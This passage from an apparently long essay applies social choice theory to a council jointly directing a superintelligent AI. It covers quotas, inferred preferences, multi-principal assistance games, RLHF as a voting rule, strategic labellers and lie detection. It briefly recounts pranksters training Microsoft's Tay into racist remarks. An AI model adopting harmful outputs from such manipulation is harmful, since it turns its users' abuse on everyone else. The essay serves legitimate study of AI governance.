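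The method assumes that wishes are independent across members and decisions, that the council knows how often each strength of feeling occurs, and that the total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each decision. If the council makes its decisions over time, members must also be patient.

When a quota covers few decisions, even honest members must often misstate how strongly they feel. Suppose each member has an even chance of feeling strongly about any decision and must claim to do so on exactly half of them. With twelve decisions, each member must misstate their feelings on about 11 per cent of them on average, and at least one member of a council of five must do so on about 45 per cent. With 52 decisions, these figures fall to 5.5 and 25 per cent.

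Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate how much such errors matter. If a doctor must follow a quota when giving one of three medicines to each of 200 patients, at most 10 per cent of the patients are expected to get the wrong one. With many patients, if the quota underestimates the need for one medicine by a percentage point, fewer than 2 per cent of prescriptions are wrong. They also prove that no rule without payments offers a better guarantee.

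A superintelligence could help by estimating the right quotas and dividing the council's work into many small, similar decisions. But if it based each member's quota on their past behaviour, members would have a reason to exaggerate now to get a larger quota later. Quotas also make little sense for a rare order, such as one to launch a weapon, that matters far more than the council's other decisions.

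Good predictions would also weaken the method. Ball and Kattwinkel cite a proof that, with a limited number of yes-or-no decisions and no payments, no useful rule makes honesty the best strategy for members who know what the others will report. If Ada's adviser could predict the other reports, it would tell her to save her strong claims for close decisions, even if she cared more about decisions whose results were certain.

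Jackson and Sonnenschein include a defence against collusion, which checks whether members' claims match more often than independent wishes would and replaces suspicious claims with random ones. But Ada and Ben may make similar claims because they want similar things. In a council with lasting factions, this test could discard honest claims along with coordinated lies.

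## When the AI infers members' wishes instead of counting votes

Lotteries, payments and vote budgets all require members to tell the AI what they want. A council could instead have the AI infer what Ada, Ben and Chen each want from how they work, spend and argue, then carry out whichever order serves the three of them best under an agreed formula. Members would cast no ballots, so they would seem to have nothing to falsify.

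The idea of inferring wishes comes from research on AI that assists a single person. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI share one goal, but only the human knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from the human's conduct. The human has no reason to mislead an AI that shares the goal, but learning is still difficult. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated game with one human that approach about 63 per cent of the best joint result, and proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

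In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study an AI that serves several people with different wishes. The AI tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each person would rather it maximised their own. Each person therefore has a reason to act as if they had wishes they don't have.

Gibbard's general theorem applies to conduct as well as ballots. Fickinger and colleagues treat each member's record of behaviour as a move in a game, and the AI's learning method as the rule that turns those moves into a result. Under a technical condition, a method gives every member a best course of conduct, whatever the others do, only if it is a random mixture of one-member and two-option rules, as Gibbard found for voting with chance.

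### Exaggerating through conduct

Many systems that learn from demonstrations use *feature matching*. The AI measures features of people's behaviour, such as hours spent on each kind of work, and pools everyone's records. It then looks for the goal that best explains the pooled records. When an AI pursues that goal, its behaviour has the same average features as those records.

Suppose the AI learns how to divide its capacity by averaging how the members divide their own working time. A member who knows this can work out what to show the AI. If Ada wants it to copy her honest division, her ideal demonstration is *n* times that division minus the sum of the other members' demonstrations, where *n* is the number of members.

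| | Medicine | Energy | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, honest | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chen | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| AI's division if all are honest | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ada, strategic | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| AI's division after that | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

According to the formula, Ada should spend 100 per cent of her time on Medicine, 20 on Energy and minus 20 on Defence. She can't spend negative time, so the closest possible division is 90, 10 and 0, which still brings the AI much nearer to what she wants.

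Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find such a distortion in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the task. Their method finds the conduct that brings the group's average closest to the member's own ideal conduct, using that closeness as a proxy for the member's payoff. The distortion it finds might therefore not be the best one for the member, but the council cannot rely on computational difficulty to prevent such distortions.

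Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, tested this with two simulated people on a grid of 30 squares with three features. One person valued only the first two features. That person did best by acting honestly when the other valued only the first feature, but did better by distorting their route when the other valued only the third. As with false ballots, a member needs to know what the others want to judge whether misrepresenting their own wishes would help, and a good adviser could help with that.

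Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, pranksters who had nothing to lose by sending extreme messages had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues, who use Tay as their real-world example, argue that this wouldn't have happened if it had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have hurt the senders.

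### Making conduct costly to fake

Their remedy is for the AI to learn only from conduct that matters to the person for its own sake. They call a method *collegial* if people get a large enough part of their payoff from their own actions. Each member then maximises β times the value of their own conduct plus the value of what the AI does, where β is the relative weight of their own conduct.

If every payoff is a whole number between 0 and *M*, honest conduct is always best when β is greater than *M*. In the simplest case, Ada and the AI each make one choice. Ada loses at least 1 point by acting against her own wishes, and this loss counts β times, while she can gain at most *M* from the AI's choice. If payoffs needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any member's best option and their next best.

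In the earlier table of utilities, Ada valued Medicine at 1 and Energy at 0.9, and no other member had a smaller gap between first and second choices. So *M* is 1, γ is 0.1, and β has to exceed 10, which means each member would have to care more than ten times as much about their own work as about the AI's.

A smaller β still removes some incentives to act strategically. Fickinger and colleagues consider plurality voting with three voters, three options and random tie-breaks. They call a voter's utilities manipulable if the voter's best action depends on what the others do. One-third of possible utilities are manipulable when β is 0, but only one-ninth when β is 1. These are shares of one voter's possible utilities, whereas the 16.7 per cent given earlier for plurality is a share of three-member profiles, so the figures aren't comparable.

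The figures come from the one situation in which lying can help a voter, when the other two back her second and third choices. Honesty then produces a three-way tie, worth the average of her three utilities, but if she backs her second choice, it wins. For Ada, a tie is worth 0.63 and Energy is worth 0.9, so she gains 0.27 by acting as if she preferred Energy. Chen gains 0.07 by acting as if he preferred Medicine. If β is 1, faking also loses Ada 0.1 and Chen 0.4 in their own work. That is enough to make Chen honest, but Ada keeps faking until β exceeds about 2.7.

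### If the AI's work dwarfs the members'

The same calculation gives a manipulable share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β. If the AI's choice matters ten times as much to a member as their own conduct, the share is 27.8 per cent. If it matters a hundred times as much, the share is 32.7 per cent, just below the 33.3 per cent for conduct with no consequences.

This is the likely situation with a superintelligence, which could presumably do more in a week than a member could in a lifetime. The earlier paper notes that the weight people put on their demonstrations falls as the AI acts more often. Once that weight is small enough, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies in full. In one simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

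A council could raise β by giving each member a share of the AI's capacity to direct alone. The AI would learn their wishes from how they used it and direct the rest on behalf of the group. If the value of the work is proportional to the capacity used, getting β above 10 in a council of three means giving each member more than 32 per cent, which leaves about 3 per cent for the council's joint orders. In a council of twenty, the same threshold leaves 0.5 per cent. Under plurality, our three members need a β of only 2.7, which leaves 11 per cent. The members would be honest because they would have so little left to decide together. This may be a good way to share research capacity, but it would be terrible for deciding whether to launch a weapon.

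The AI could instead study how members behaved before anyone expected it to watch. They weren't trying to influence the AI then, so this evidence is much harder to manipulate. But it gives little evidence of what members think about orders that nobody could have given at the time, and it goes out of date as members change their minds.

Members who act honestly also reveal mainly what they like best, which may not be enough for the AI to find a good compromise. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would pick it if choosing alone.

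One proposed procedure draws out members' full rankings. The AI lets members take turns choosing an action, and carries it out only if that member hasn't chosen it before. Impatient members therefore work down their lists from the top. The AI then makes a final choice that favours options people chose early. The total benefit falls short of the best possible by a factor that grows at most in proportion to √(*m* log *m*) for *m* options. But the procedure is unsuitable for orders that the council can't undo, because it carries out members' choices along the way and makes its final choice completely at random about half the time.

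### What training on human feedback already does

Language models already learn from many people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank answers as a Borda count would.

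Halpern and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can give every answer its own score and is trained on unlimited comparisons. The model predicts that a randomly chosen person prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r* is the score. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates against random alternatives, which is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

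If developers first replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict, as they often do, the result is Copeland's rule instead. Real reward models also can't score each answer separately, because changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that training can then give an answer a lower score than one that everybody likes less.

They also describe a newer method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't use scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. If there is a majority winner, the method always picks it. With the original preferences of Ada, Ben and Chen, it would pick each order a third of the time. This handles cycles more gracefully than an arbitrary tie-break, but Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance implies that it isn't strategy-proof.

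#### Strategic labellers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when labellers, the people making the comparisons, want to steer the result. They prove that a single strategic labeller can make one recent method's outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group, even with plenty of data. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about.

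In the worst case, any strategy-proof training method with *k* labellers achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare, which is a third for a council of three and 5 per cent for a council of twenty. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies Gibbard's results. For example, suppose the method always follows Ada, one of three members. Medicine is worth 10 to her and nothing to the other two, while Energy is worth 9.9 to her and 10 to each of them. The AI picks Medicine, for a total of 10 out of a possible 29.9.

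Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature separately, and allows for errors by assuming the least favourable estimates. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeller, the limit on what anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

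The method works less well for a council than for a crowd. Part of its welfare shortfall shrinks with more comparisons, but another part, proportional to √(*d*/*k*), shrinks only as the number of labellers, *k*, grows. That second part is about 2.6 times as large for three members as for twenty. The guarantee also assumes that the AI can deliver any combination of features, which is false when members are dividing a fixed capacity. Separate medians, discussed earlier, have the same problem.

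#### A limiting case that is strategy-proof

Ordinary training from feedback becomes strategy-proof in one special case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers the case where labellers always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, and the training questions match those the AI will face in use. The AI then settles each question separately according to the labellers' votes on it. If each labeller's weight also stays the same across questions, the result is equivalent on average to a random dictatorship.

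Real labellers are less consistent, so they can manipulate the result by exaggerating their preferences. In the standard model, someone who prefers an answer by one unit chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If Ada, one of three equal labellers, has that preference but chooses the answer every time, the AI gives it 9 percentage points more often. The paper proves that under this model exaggerating always helps, and exaggerating more helps more. The special case is safe because everyone's labels are already as extreme as possible, but those labels contain no information about how strongly anyone feels.

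In the worst case, random dictatorship loses nearly all the available welfare. The paper found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the losses were smaller where majorities were larger. Council members dividing power among themselves would probably disagree more sharply. The result also assumes that a member's benefits from different questions add up, which is false when one order rules out another.

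These results are mostly theorems and simulations, not observations of labellers gaming a real system. Labellers have often had little opportunity to act as rivals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose the labellers for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it was likely to reject candidates who agreed with those researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. A council can't exclude members for disagreeing, because its decision rule exists to settle their disagreements.

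An AI might also try to learn a voting rule that resists lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews neural networks trained to run auctions and votes. Some training methods search for the most profitable lie and penalise the network according to how much the liar gains. If the search is weak, the rule looks safe in training but fails against someone who can find better lies, which is worrying if the members have superhuman advisers.

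### An AI that knows every wish

Suppose the AI knew exactly what each member wanted and how strongly, and ignored what they said. Misreporting would be pointless. The council could also use rules that work well only when members are honest. In an earlier example, all three members valued Housing at 9, but drawing lots gave them an average of 3.3 each. An AI that knew this could choose Housing.

The cycle would remain even if the AI inferred members' wishes, because it came from their true rankings. Arrow's theorem would still limit any rule that had to produce a consistent ranking as those wishes changed. The AI could add up utilities instead, but someone would have to choose the weights, and members would have as much reason to fight over the formula as they had to fight over the order of votes.

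Members may also lack settled wishes for the AI to infer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research showing that people often answer questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how they are asked. In data used to train AI, removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Council members would face many orders that nobody had considered before. If Ada has no settled view on an order, the AI has to decide which of her possible views counts.

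#### Changing what you want

Even if the AI reads minds perfectly, members can have a reason to change what they want. In the first Borda example, Ada got Medicine by pretending to like Energy least. If she really came to like Energy least, the AI would read her wishes correctly and Medicine would still win. In general, a member who could gain by reporting a false ranking could gain just as much by coming to hold it, judged by her original wishes. So if members can give themselves any ranking, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

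Changing a wish is harder than casting a false ballot, but members can do it indirectly. In the table of utilities, Energy had a total of 1.9, Medicine 1.6 and Defence 1.5. Suppose Chen makes an investment that gains him 0.5 if the AI works on Defence and loses him 0.5 if it doesn't. The totals become 2.0 for Defence, 1.4 for Energy and 1.1 for Medicine, so the AI chooses Defence. Without lying, Chen has raised his own utility from 0 to 1.5.

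An AI that knew everything about Chen would know why he invested, and could ignore wishes that members acquired to influence it. But motives are often mixed, and Chen may also have believed in the project. The council could instead tell the AI to use everyone's wishes as they stood on a certain date, but then members who had since honestly learned something would be bound by views they no longer held.

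#### Appointing extreme delegates

A member can also hand their seat to someone whose true wishes will move the outcome closer to what the member wants. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. If the AI averages members' true wishes about defence spending, delegation has the same effect as exaggeration did in the earlier example. Instead of falsely reporting 100 per cent, Chen appoints a delegate who truly wants it, and Ada and Ben respond by appointing delegates who truly want no defence spending.

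The median rule removes the temptation to appoint an extremist delegate for the same reason that it removes the temptation to lie. Appointing one also has a drawback, because an extremist on defence will have views on everything else the council decides. The AI could infer the original members' wishes instead of their delegates', but this doesn't work for seats that change hands permanently. If the President in *AI 2027* could choose all the officials on the Oversight Committee, he could fill five to ten seats with people who sincerely agreed with him.

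### Catching lies

A real AI would probably fall somewhere between taking members at their word and knowing everything. Economists study *partial verification*, in which a system detects a lie only if it is far enough from the truth. Fickinger and colleagues describe their approach as a softer version of this, because people can still lie but lose something by doing so.

Catching large lies limits the damage under some rules. If the AI averages the members' figures for defence and rejects any report more than 10 points from the truth, Chen can raise the result by only 3.3 points instead of 10. With rankings, though, a small lie can be enough to change the outcome, as when Ada swapped only her second and third choices in her false Borda ranking.

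Even if the AI caught every lie except a swap of two neighbouring orders in a member's ranking, the council would have no more strategy-proof rules to choose from. Suppose a rule is immune to such swaps. If Ada moves Defence from just below Energy to just above it, the winner can only change from Energy to Defence, because any other change would let her gain from either that swap or its reverse. A larger lie is a series of swaps, each of which lifts an order above one she truly prefers. Each change in the result therefore gives her something she likes less, so the whole lie can't help her. This means a rule that is immune to these swaps is immune to all lies, and if it has three or more possible winners and doesn't use chance, it must have a dictator.

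Penalties could still deter people. If the AI catches half of all lies and discards the ones it catches, lying makes a member worse off on average whenever the penalty is larger than the gain from an undetected lie. But perhaps no penalty is large enough when the prize is permanent control of the AI, especially if the winner could cancel the penalty. If the AI wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest reports, a council of twenty that voted weekly would see about ten false accusations a year. The members would also have to trust the AI's judgement of whose wishes were sincere, which they might have no way to check.

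Facts are easier to check than wishes. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study apps that ask drivers about traffic and later learn from road sensors who was right. Their method gives more weight to people whose reports turn out to be accurate, and they prove that this makes honest reporting each person's best strategy. The AI could treat members' forecasts the same way. If Ada says that the Medicine project will succeed within a year, the AI can wait and see, and give less weight to her next forecast if she was wrong. It has no similar way to check whether she really prefers Medicine to Energy. To use this method safely, the council would have to ask for forecasts separately from wishes, so that a member who predicted badly didn't also lose their say over what the AI should do.
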